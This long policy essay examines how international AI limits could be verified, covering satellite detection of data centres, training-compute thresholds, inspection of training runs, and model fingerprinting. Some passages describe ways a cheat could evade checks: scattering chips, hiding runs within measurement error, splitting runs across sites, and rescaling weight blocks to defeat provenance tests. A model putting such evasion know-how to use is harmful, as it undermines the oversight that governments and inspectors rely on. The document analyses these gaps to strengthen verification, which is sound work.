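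Chip factories are closer to battleships in how long they take to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that adding chip-making capacity takes several years, and TSMC's Arizona factory took about as long to build as the battleship *North Carolina*.

A six-month head start meant little among battleships. But the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, so a site that opens six months early may have more capacity than any other when it opens.

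The chips also don't have to arrive during construction. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing power at $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. A government could keep chips in storage and build empty halls, with power and cooling, for about a third of the full price. Epoch AI allows three months to install servers in a finished hall at Horinger, so the government could break a limit a few months after deciding to. The Washington treaty left a similar gap by letting navies store the guns of scrapped ships.

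### Finding a site and estimating its size

Analysts searching for data centres usually begin with a news report, a company announcement or a rumour. Epoch AI learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, and reports placed some of them in Madison County. Its analysts found a large area of freshly cleared land on satellite images of the county, and the buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

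Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans;
- a row of backup generators, mostly diesel;
- a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid.

Diesel generators pollute the air, so American companies normally need a permit for them. Local governments often publish these permits, which can give the number and capacity of the generators.

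Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting its cooling units, measuring their fans and applying a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so a site's cooling capacity shows roughly how much power its chips can draw. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the formula gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts.

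That case was unusually good. Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so New Carlisle could easily be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The *Yamato* was also about 1.4 times as heavy as the foreign reports of 1938 suggested, and that was the worst error navies made about a battleship's weight between the wars. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, its cooling estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of it, but it had adjusted the formula using the same figures, which makes the method look better than it is. At Fairwater, Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building, which was unrealistic for its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

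Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* implies about 480 for the Chinese site, because Huawei's chips do less computing with the same electricity. An observer who knew only the site's power and assumed it used American chips would overstate its capacity by a factor of about two and a half. Satellites cannot see the chips, so unless the owner says what is inside, Epoch AI has to infer them from its estimates of who owns which types.

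Construction is easier to follow. Epoch AI tracked the Horinger site from land clearing in October 2023 until its third AI building was running in August 2026. To judge whether buildings were operating, its analysts looked for blurred colours on the cooling fans, which meant the fans were turning, and in one case used cars parked outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with what the owners had announced and found inconsistencies.

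### When a site is too small to find

Large sites are visible mainly because of their cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how this changes as a site shrinks. About 10,000 H100-equivalents draw 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large chillers, but fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the site would look odd. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

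Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, based largely on one test of a program that looked for data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. They acknowledge the reliance on a single study and say that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the real limit may also be higher, because the program had a much easier task than an analyst searching a whole country, and Epoch AI says sites below 100 megawatts are already harder to find.

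An owner can hide a data centre in an existing building. SpaceXAI used one, though not to hide anything. Epoch AI says Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest looking for heat, since a data centre may stay at a nearly constant temperature all day, and mention ways to detect underground construction. Both methods would help most once someone had a place in mind.

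Records set a loose limit on how much computing power could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They think much of the rest is also traceable, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, nearly as many as Colossus 2 has. They think even a site of 100,000 would be hard to hide, but do not think anyone could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

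Scattering the chips makes them easier to hide. Suppose a cheat splits 100,000 H100-equivalents among 100 buildings, each with a 99 per cent chance of escaping notice. The chance that all 100 escape is 37 per cent. Finding one would prove cheating but would not show where the other 99 were. The cheat would also need supplies and staff at 100 places and would find it harder to use the chips together on one training run.

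A larger staff means more people who might reveal a secret site. According to Baker, nuclear inspectors have investigated secret facilities in four countries, in three of those cases mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres also need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' sales records could reveal a site that nobody had photographed.

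### What the building does not show

An attaché who saw a battleship's hull knew what the ship was for, even if he misjudged its weight, but someone who finds a data centre learns only where some computers are. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as the users of Colossus 2. Who uses a site, and how much of it, is often secret. A site can also run many jobs at once, and its users can change those jobs without any change that a satellite could see.

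It can be hard to tell whether a building holds AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Epoch AI did distinguish them at Horinger, where two zones had the heavy cooling that AI work needs and a third did not. Both can be right, because new AI chips need much more cooling than ordinary servers, but that cooling isn't visible at every building that holds them.

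A limit on all large data centres would also cover the computers that run email, banking and online shops. A 2023 estimate, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, probably an undercount. Electricity records would not identify the AI sites, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also use a lot of power day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A government that wanted to limit only AI sites would have to let inspectors into the others to show what they were used for.

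Raising the threshold to 100 megawatts would spare most ordinary computing, but companies would probably build 99-megawatt sites, as navies built cruisers at the 10,000-ton limit. Such a cap would still hinder training more than everyday use, as long as developers could not link many small sites cheaply. Larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models, while a company can answer customers' questions from many smaller ones.

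### Limiting the factories instead

Chip factories are fewer than data centres and harder to replace. Factories that make the most advanced chips use machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. A secret factory could become possible if dangerous models come to need fewer or simpler chips, but they argue that it would still be easier to find than a data centre holding the chips needed for a violation.

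A rival who can count factories still does not know how many chips they make. Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines, checking purchases of materials, and monitoring what leaves the site, all of which need the factory's cooperation.

China's experience gives some idea of what a limit on chipmaking machines could do. ASML has not sold EUV machines to China, and Epoch AI describes Huawei as stuck on older manufacturing processes. Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Lithography is only part of the reason, since Huawei is also short of memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, it would make only about 11 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. The restrictions have slowed China but not stopped it, and enforcing them did not require finding every Chinese data centre.

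However, a limit on factories or EUV machines would not affect existing chips, just as the ban on new battleship keels left the old fleets in service. Owners could keep using millions of these chips for several years. The limit would also affect phones and laptops, because factories use the same machines to make processors for them.

A limit on the fast memory would do less harm to ordinary computing, because most of that memory goes into AI chips, much as steelworks sold thick armour plate almost entirely to navies. But the companies that make fast memory also make memory for ordinary computers, and an outsider looking at a memory factory could not tell how much of its output was the restricted kind.

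## Counting training runs

A limit on chips, data centres or factories would restrict a lot of ordinary computing. A limit on training runs could avoid this, because it would apply only to developers of very large models. The European Union and California already use the amount of computing in a model's training to decide which developers must follow extra safety rules. But a training run is an event rather than an object, and developers rarely make a model in one uninterrupted stretch, so anyone counting runs has to decide where each one starts and stops.

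### Where a run begins and ends

A developer usually begins a language model with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. The developer then adjusts the weights further. Fine-tuning trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones.

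The developer also saves copies of the weights during training and can resume from one months later. If it resumes twice, an observer could count one run or three. Another company can continue training from a copy if the developer publishes it.

Some of the computing goes into making synthetic data, which is text or other material that models generate for training new models. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the student's total includes the teacher's training, a small model can have a very large total, and if one teacher had ten students, the same computing would be counted in all ten totals. If the teacher's training is left out, the student's total can be small even though much of its ability came from the teacher.

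Developers also abandon runs that go wrong. The navies had a similar problem with unfinished ships, and they bargained over the *Mutsu* instead of agreeing on a test of completion. A rule that applies to every developer needs a general test for whether an abandoned run counts.

### What the rules add up

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate this number of operations.

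The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run. Everything the same developer later does to the model is part of that life, so the computing used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and continued training from a saved copy all counts toward one total. The developer must also count the computing that produced any other weights it merged into the model, and the computing it used to generate private synthetic data. If it generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10, it must count the computing used for all 100.

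It can leave out:

- synthetic data that is open to the public;
- safety tests and other evaluations;
- experiments that only taught its staff something;
- the training of separate models that score the main model's attempts;
- the training of a teacher model used for distillation.

The Commission does not explicitly mention abandoned runs. Its general rule is to count all computing that contributed to the model's abilities, so a developer would apparently count an abandoned run only if the final model reused its weights.

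California's threshold is ten times higher. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data or distillation. It also covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to cross the threshold, so a company could fall under the law even if it abandons the run.

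The table applies both rules to an invented model. The amounts are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Work | Amount | Commission | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial runs | 0.5 | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned large run, nothing reused | 1.5 | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Teacher model | 4 | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Pre-training | 7 | Counted | Counted |
| Private synthetic data | 1 | Counted | Not mentioned |
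| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 | Counted | Counted |
| Safety tests | 0.5 | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Total | 17 | 10.5 | 9.5 |

The developer used 1.7 × 10^26 operations, but its total under the Commission's guidance is 1.05 × 10^26. The model falls just below California's threshold if the state counts only what its law names, and just above it if the state treats synthetic data as part of the original run.

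Under a separate Commission rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could add almost 10^25, nearly the whole EU threshold, without taking on those duties. The Commission says it uses a fraction because the same change takes more computing on a larger model. It admits that few modifications meet the test today.

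Developers can estimate the total by any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. The declared weights of the *Mogami*, the *Littorio* and the *Bismarck* would all have been within that margin.

### What is in force

The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began, according to EUbusiness. The California law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires developers to publish a report with each new model above the threshold. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

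Neither rule limits how large a run can be or how many a company can carry out. Both define what they cover, as the Washington treaty defined a capital ship, but they have no equivalent of the treaty's tonnage totals.

The Commission's threshold is also only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its abilities or impact are comparable, which partly makes up for leaving out teacher models. This flexibility suits a regulator that can ask a company for more information, but two rival governments would find it harder to agree on exceptions.

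EU developers must estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. They may therefore have to report a model before it is finished, which is closer to reporting a warship when its keel is laid than when it is completed.

### How quickly a cluster crosses a threshold

The Commission's formula for estimating a run from its hardware is

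*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *C* is the total in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *L* the running time in seconds, *H* each chip's maximum speed and *U* the average share of that speed the chips achieve. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers, and achieve 35 per cent of that speed, together they perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second. They reach 10^25 FLOP in about 286,000 seconds, or 3.3 days.

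The largest AI site in September 2024 had about 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of 1.1 million, and another tenfold increase would take about two years at the recent rate of growth.

| Threshold | 100,000 H100s | 1.1 million | 11 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 3.3 days | 7.2 hours | 43 minutes |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | 33 days | 3 days | 7.2 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 165 days | 15 days | 36 hours |

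These times are optimistic because they assume that the whole site works on one run and that larger clusters are as efficient as smaller ones. Still, the largest site can now cross California's threshold in less time than the largest site of 2024 needed to cross the EU's.

A much smaller cluster can also cross the thresholds if it runs longer. Over 90 days, about 3,700 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP while drawing roughly 4 megawatts, well below Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt minimum for reliable detection. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take 37,000 H100s and about 37 megawatts, so a threshold at California's level would be much easier to monitor from outside.

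The number format matters too, because the Commission counts every operation equally. A run that used the faster 8-bit numbers throughout could cross the threshold in half the time, so an inspector who knew only how long the chips had run could misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two.

Better hardware puts more models above a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but better training methods let developers make equally capable models with less computing, which is a reason to lower it. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold for either reason. Under a treaty, both governments would need to agree to each change, and they might disagree about which effect was larger.

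*Verifying International Agreements on AI* instead defines large-scale computing as the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Five thousand H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That total would rise automatically as chips improved, but governments would have to agree on which chips were high-end.

### How many models are above the thresholds

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It later estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The current number of models above each threshold must be higher, but outsiders can't easily estimate it.

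The stock of chips does not give a useful upper limit on the number of training runs. At 35 per cent of their maximum speed, the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could complete about 18,000 runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year, or 1,800 of 10^26. Companies use many of those chips to answer customers' questions, and outsiders do not know what share they use for training.

Analysts can estimate the computing used to train a single model with the hardware formula, or by multiplying 6 by the number of weights and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in training. In the Commission's example, 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The second formula works only for some kinds of language model and omits the computing that a model uses to generate its attempts during reinforcement learning.

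Both methods are easy when a developer publishes the inputs, but developers of closed models, whose weights are not public, often keep the inputs secret. Suppose an analyst knows only that a company used between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s for 50 to 100 days, at between 30 and 50 per cent of their maximum speed. The total could be from 6.5 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the analyst could not tell whether the model was above California's threshold.

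The laws do little to fill this gap for the public. California requires a developer to publish details of a new model such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not the computing used to train it. In the EU, a developer reports the total computing used to the Commission, to two significant figures, and explains its method. The Commission may therefore know much more than outside analysts, but only about models whose developers want to sell or release them in the EU. California's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027 on whether to update the state's definitions, and consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

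### Checking a declared run

The best-known design for checking runs comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. It has three parts:

- Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
- The developer keeps enough records of each run to prove how it produced those weights.
- Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can collect a large number of chips without snapshots.

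An inspector could then retrieve a snapshot from a chip and ask the developer for the matching records. Without the snapshots, a developer could show accurate records of a small run and omit a large one. The design does not apply to consumer devices and is meant to keep the developer's data and methods confidential.

To test the records, an inspector could repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and check that they produce roughly the same weights. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 1,000 parts and falsifies the records of 100. An inspector who repeats 30 parts has about a 96 per cent chance of choosing at least one with false records. But repeating 30 parts would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or ten days on 10,000 H100s, so the inspector would need a large cluster that both sides trusted. If the developer had falsified only 10 parts, the chance would drop to about 26 per cent.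 *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a developer might be able to fake results that pass this test, so inspectors would need other checks too.

The same paper proposes six layers of verification.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
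| Sensors | Meters measure power use and other physical signs of activity | Researchers have not solved some of the technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many staff know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Others cannot easily check the findings |

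The paper argues that each layer, if fully developed, could check a whole agreement. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared runs happened as described and followed the rules. They would also have to rule out secret work on both known and hidden clusters. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so excellent checks on declared runs would not compensate for poor checks on hidden clusters.

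The layers that depend on people could start soonest, because they need no new technology. The first three layers need much more research. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the security features that on-chip checks would need. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since even 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Parts of the verification technology exist. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used chip security features to run safety tests confidentially. Other developers have released a limited tool that produces signed certificates of how a model was made. These projects show that a cooperative company could prove some facts about a model without revealing the rest, but not that inspectors could catch a government hiding a training run.

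### Runs that nobody declares

Inspectors could look for undeclared work at a known site by comparing the computing its chips did with the computing its owner declared, but a run could be hidden within the measurement error. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of 5 per cent over a year is about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for five runs at the EU's threshold but not one at California's. At a site the size of Colossus 2, the same percentage is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for six runs at California's threshold. Inspectors would therefore need to measure larger sites more accurately to catch a run of the same size.

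A developer might also split a run among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that each site could look too small to matter, and that a government in control of its data centres might disguise training as ordinary use. Chips normally need to exchange data much faster to train a model than to answer users' questions, so one proposal is to limit the speed of the links between groups of chips. This might block large training runs while allowing ordinary use, and the limit is probably feasible with existing technology. But the paper lists many drawbacks, and the idea depends on current training methods.

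Splitting a run across sites or companies also makes it harder to count. Epoch AI's 10-kilometre rule for data centres would treat distant sites as separate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats all the chips that one organisation controls as one cluster, wherever they are. That works for one company with several sites. If companies in different countries each did part of a run, governments would have to decide who should have declared it, and each country would need the others' records to calculate the total.

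In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers how an agreement might work if it required the United States and China to declare in advance every training run above a threshold. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was doing, but would not limit the size of runs. Daley thinks inspectors still could not prove that there were no hidden runs.

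His first warning, which builds on Coe and Vaynman, is that records showing a run was below the threshold might also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing and which data centres did national security work. His second is that better analysis would help inspectors catch cheating but would also help them learn secrets from harmless data, including data they had stored for years. Governments might respond by sharing less, which would leave more doubt about hidden runs.

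The third warning is that politicians, not engineers, decide how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a measurement, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects similar disputes over how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly. Opponents could treat every possible way of cheating as proof that the agreement was worthless. Satisfying them would take more intrusive inspections, which would revive the fear of spying.

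This cycle is plausible, but Daley does not show how strong it would be. The nuclear record gives some reason for optimism because, according to Baker, the strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. After inspectors nearly failed to stop Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, governments strengthened the system. The British Admiralty was also willing to accept some doubt about the tonnage of foreign ships.

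Inspectors would have much less time to find a hidden training run than they had to find a nuclear weapons programme or a battleship. A large site could cross California's threshold in three days. Daley points out that inspectors who discovered a run only after the developer had finished and copied the model could report it, but too late to warn anyone. He therefore wants chips that report on a run while it is under way and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

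## Counting model weights

A training run produces a model's weights. A treaty could limit how many different models a country has, how many copies it stores, or how many copies it runs at once. Each of these counts has a different problem.

### Stored copies

A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the top open models, whose weights anyone can download, at about that size. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international halt to advanced AI development. A terabyte fits on a portable drive and crosses a 10-gigabit network link in about 13 minutes. A second copy of a model costs almost nothing to make, whereas Japan had to build the battleship *Musashi* from the keel up even though it already had the plans for the *Yamato*.

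A second stored copy of a model's weights also adds almost nothing except insurance against losing the first. Two battleships could fight in two places, but a government with a thousand stored copies can do no more than one with ten. Only a limit of zero copies would matter, and checking it would require proof that every copy was gone.

The Washington treaty's scrapping rules let rivals see a wreck or watch a ship being broken up. A developer can wipe a drive in front of an inspector, but the inspector learns only that this drive is empty. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem", partly because ordinary training already leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in saved checkpoints. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone might still extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider.

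The odds of eliminating every copy of a model are poor even when most of the deletions are real. Suppose a model has 100 copies, and each has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 63 per cent, and the others can be restored from a single copy.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how nuclear inspectors measured neutrons to tell apart two missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which a treaty banned. They argue that nuclear verification works because trained experts can independently check physical measurements, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful behaviour in advance. Stored weights are at least as hard to verify. An encrypted copy looks like random data to anyone without the key, so an inspector could read the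 whole drive and still not know what was on it.

### Which files are the same model

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and in practice nobody can construct a different file that matches it. An inspector who has the hash of a declared model can therefore confirm that a file is exactly that model. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a state could update any software after the inspectors leave, so the check is good only for the moment it is made.

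Any edit also changes the hash completely. If a developer alters one weight in a trillion, the model behaves as before but no longer matches the recorded hash. Fine-tuning changes far more weights, as does compressing the model to half a byte per weight. The Washington treaty let a navy add 3,000 tons of protection to a battleship and still counted it as the same ship, but under a hash, a model with any altered weight would count as a different one.

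A treaty would therefore need a test of whether one model derives from another, to decide when two different files count as one model. In *Who Built This Model?* (2026), Chen, Shang and Liu developed one that compares weights directly. A model processes text in a series of stages, or layers. They calculate the overall size of the weights in each layer, from first to last, and measure how closely the resulting profiles of two models match, with 1 being a perfect match. They tried the method on more than 110 pairs of models.

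| Pair of models | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained independently | 0.31 on average |
| Different generations from one developer (Qwen2.5 and Qwen3) | 0.48 on average |
| Different sizes in one series | 0.65 on average, 0.93 at most |
| Further training of the same base model | 0.997 at least |
| A base model and a version compressed to half a byte per weight | 1.000 |
| A base model and a version trained on another model's answers | 0.999 |

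The test very clearly separates versions of one base model from other models, even after compression, merging or the removal of up to 30 per cent of the weights. It is less reliable for models that are more loosely related. It scores a pair from the same series higher than an unrelated pair 85 per cent of the time. Adding random noise to the weights cut the score for two sizes of Google's Gemma model from 0.62 to 0.03.

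A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could probably also defeat the simple version of the test. Some blocks of weights work in pairs, so doubling every number in one block and halving every number in its partner distorts the profile without changing the model's answers. Other methods compare the combined effect of each pair, which stays the same.

Mistakes matter because claiming that one model derives from another can be an accusation. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) argues that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE may derive from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, which Huawei denied. The paper compares how widely the weights are spread in each layer of the two models. When Chen and colleagues tested a measure of this kind, it gave a score of 0.956 to models that Meta and DeepSeek had trained separately. The accusation could still be right, but a high score on this measure is weak evidence unless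 it is very close to 1.

Both methods need access to the weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use only a model's answers. They give two models the same random prompts, count how often both produce the same next token, and check whether the two agree more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, one model was derived from the other in 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs they flagged, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of all such pairs. The largest model had 4 billion weights, and they did not test the method against anyone trying to avoid detection. They say that heavy modification could hide a model's origin.

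Even with a perfect test for whether one model was derived from another, a treaty would still have to define what counts as one model. One test collection has 57 original models and 383 derived from them. Counting only the originals would give a total of 57, while counting every file would give several hundred. Counting originals is easier to enforce, but it would allow unlimited further training, which can make a model much more capable.

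### Imitation

Distillation makes a model's identity even less clear, because the student need not contain any of the teacher's weights. For example, the last row of the table shows a model that DeepSeek built by training a Qwen model on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The test correctly links it to Qwen, but the paper does not test whether the weights also reveal the teacher.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for identifying the teacher model a student was distilled from. The researchers collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how much more likely the student is to produce each one than an earlier version of the student was. The teacher whose answers gained most is the suspect. The method picked the right teacher from ten candidates for all seven real models tested, though it was DeepSeek-R1 every time. When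 the researchers had only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. Many companies show users only final answers or summaries of the reasoning, so outsiders could not use the method to detect distillation from those companies' models.

It is harder to tell whether a model was distilled from any of the suspected teachers. The detector was right 82.9 per cent of the time on students it had not seen during calibration, but only 60.5 per cent on new teachers, where guessing would score 50. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) reports detecting every distilled model at a 2 per cent significance level, but it tested only one small teacher and one type of small student.

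All these methods compare a model with a known candidate. They might show that a model on sale descends from a declared one or was trained on its answers. They could not reveal a teacher model that a government had kept secret, because nobody outside the government would have its answers to compare.

### Running copies

A stored model does nothing until someone loads it onto chips. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model, and 16 leave some room for the temporary data it uses while running. At 16 chips per copy, the 100,000 chips that trained such a model could run about 6,250 copies of it.

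Hardware limits how many copies of a model can run at once, so limiting use means counting chips. The usual unit, the H100-equivalent, is poorly suited to this because it measures arithmetic speed, while the number of copies depends largely on memory. Nvidia's H20, the chip it designed for China, has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 11 of them can hold a model that needs 1,000 gigabytes. Those 11 chips count as fewer than two H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. A treaty limit in H100-equivalents would therefore allow about eight times as many copies on H20s as on H100s, though the H20s would do some of the work more slowly.

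The number of running copies is also a poor measure of use. One copy can serve many users at once, and an owner can start or stop copies within minutes, so a count could be wrong within hours. The total computing power available is a better measure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them.

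Small installations are the main gap. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a container of a hundred H100-equivalents, cooled by ordinary air conditioning. If it held H100s, it could run six copies of a one-terabyte model. Barnett therefore expects that containing a dangerous model would require monitoring even small clusters, which he considers much harder than restricting training.

### Released and stolen weights

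Developers have published many capable models since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. The investor Tunguz dates the release of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot, to 16 July 2026. At one byte per weight it would fill 2.8 terabytes, and 40 H100s could run it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and another open model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks as the closed models that companies pay for. In agentic tasks, a model carries out several steps on its own.

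Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, up slightly from Epoch AI's earlier figure of three months. The gap on its index, which combines many tests of ability, is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and puts the lag at 3.4 months for the open model GLM-5.2.

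Both figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months. Either way, if the pattern continued, even perfect security at every closed developer would keep an ability out of general circulation for less than a year. A limit on weights would therefore also have to apply to developers who publish theirs.

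Publication cannot be undone once thousands of people have downloaded the file. If only a small group has received it, Barnett thinks authorities might still stop the spread, but they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies.

The best-known leak of restricted weights happened in 2023, when Meta tried to limit access to its LLaMA model and someone posted it on the forum 4chan. Since then, large developers have often complained about distillation, and Rawat and colleagues note repeated reports of it on an industrial scale. The public record of weight thefts is probably incomplete, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice.

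### Access and custody

Governments cannot count copies of a model's weights once they have spread, but they can control who has access to the model before its release and where the weights are kept. If the weights never leave one data centre, inspectors can monitor that building instead of looking for running copies everywhere.

Large weight files are harder to smuggle out. If a site could send out no more than one megabyte a second, enough for roughly 250,000 tokens of answers, smuggling out a terabyte over the network would take its entire allowance for more than eleven days. Compressing the weights from one byte each to half a byte would halve that time. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying out drives. The developer could also encrypt the weights and keep the keys in a few secure devices, which inspectors could count.

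These measures work best against thieves and careless staff. A treaty between rivals also has to restrain the developer and its own government, who control the building and may have had the weights before anyone encrypted them. Inspectors could watch the exits, but they would need to stay permanently, and each side would have to let the other into its most sensitive sites.

Unlearning, which means removing a dangerous ability while keeping the rest of the model, would make custody of the weights less important. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates current techniques as insufficient and estimates that better ones are one to five years away. It adds that the removal might have to survive later fine-tuning. Otherwise a developer could restore the ability, as Japan restored the *Hiei*, and would probably need much less than the 38 months Japan took.

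All of these controls can fail if they start too late. Barnett wants governments to prevent dangerous models from being trained. If someone trains one anyway, he wants governments at least to monitor how the developer uses it and watch for weights leaving the site. He warns that this may not be enough, because copies could have left before monitoring began. Inspectors would therefore have to be in place before the training run started.
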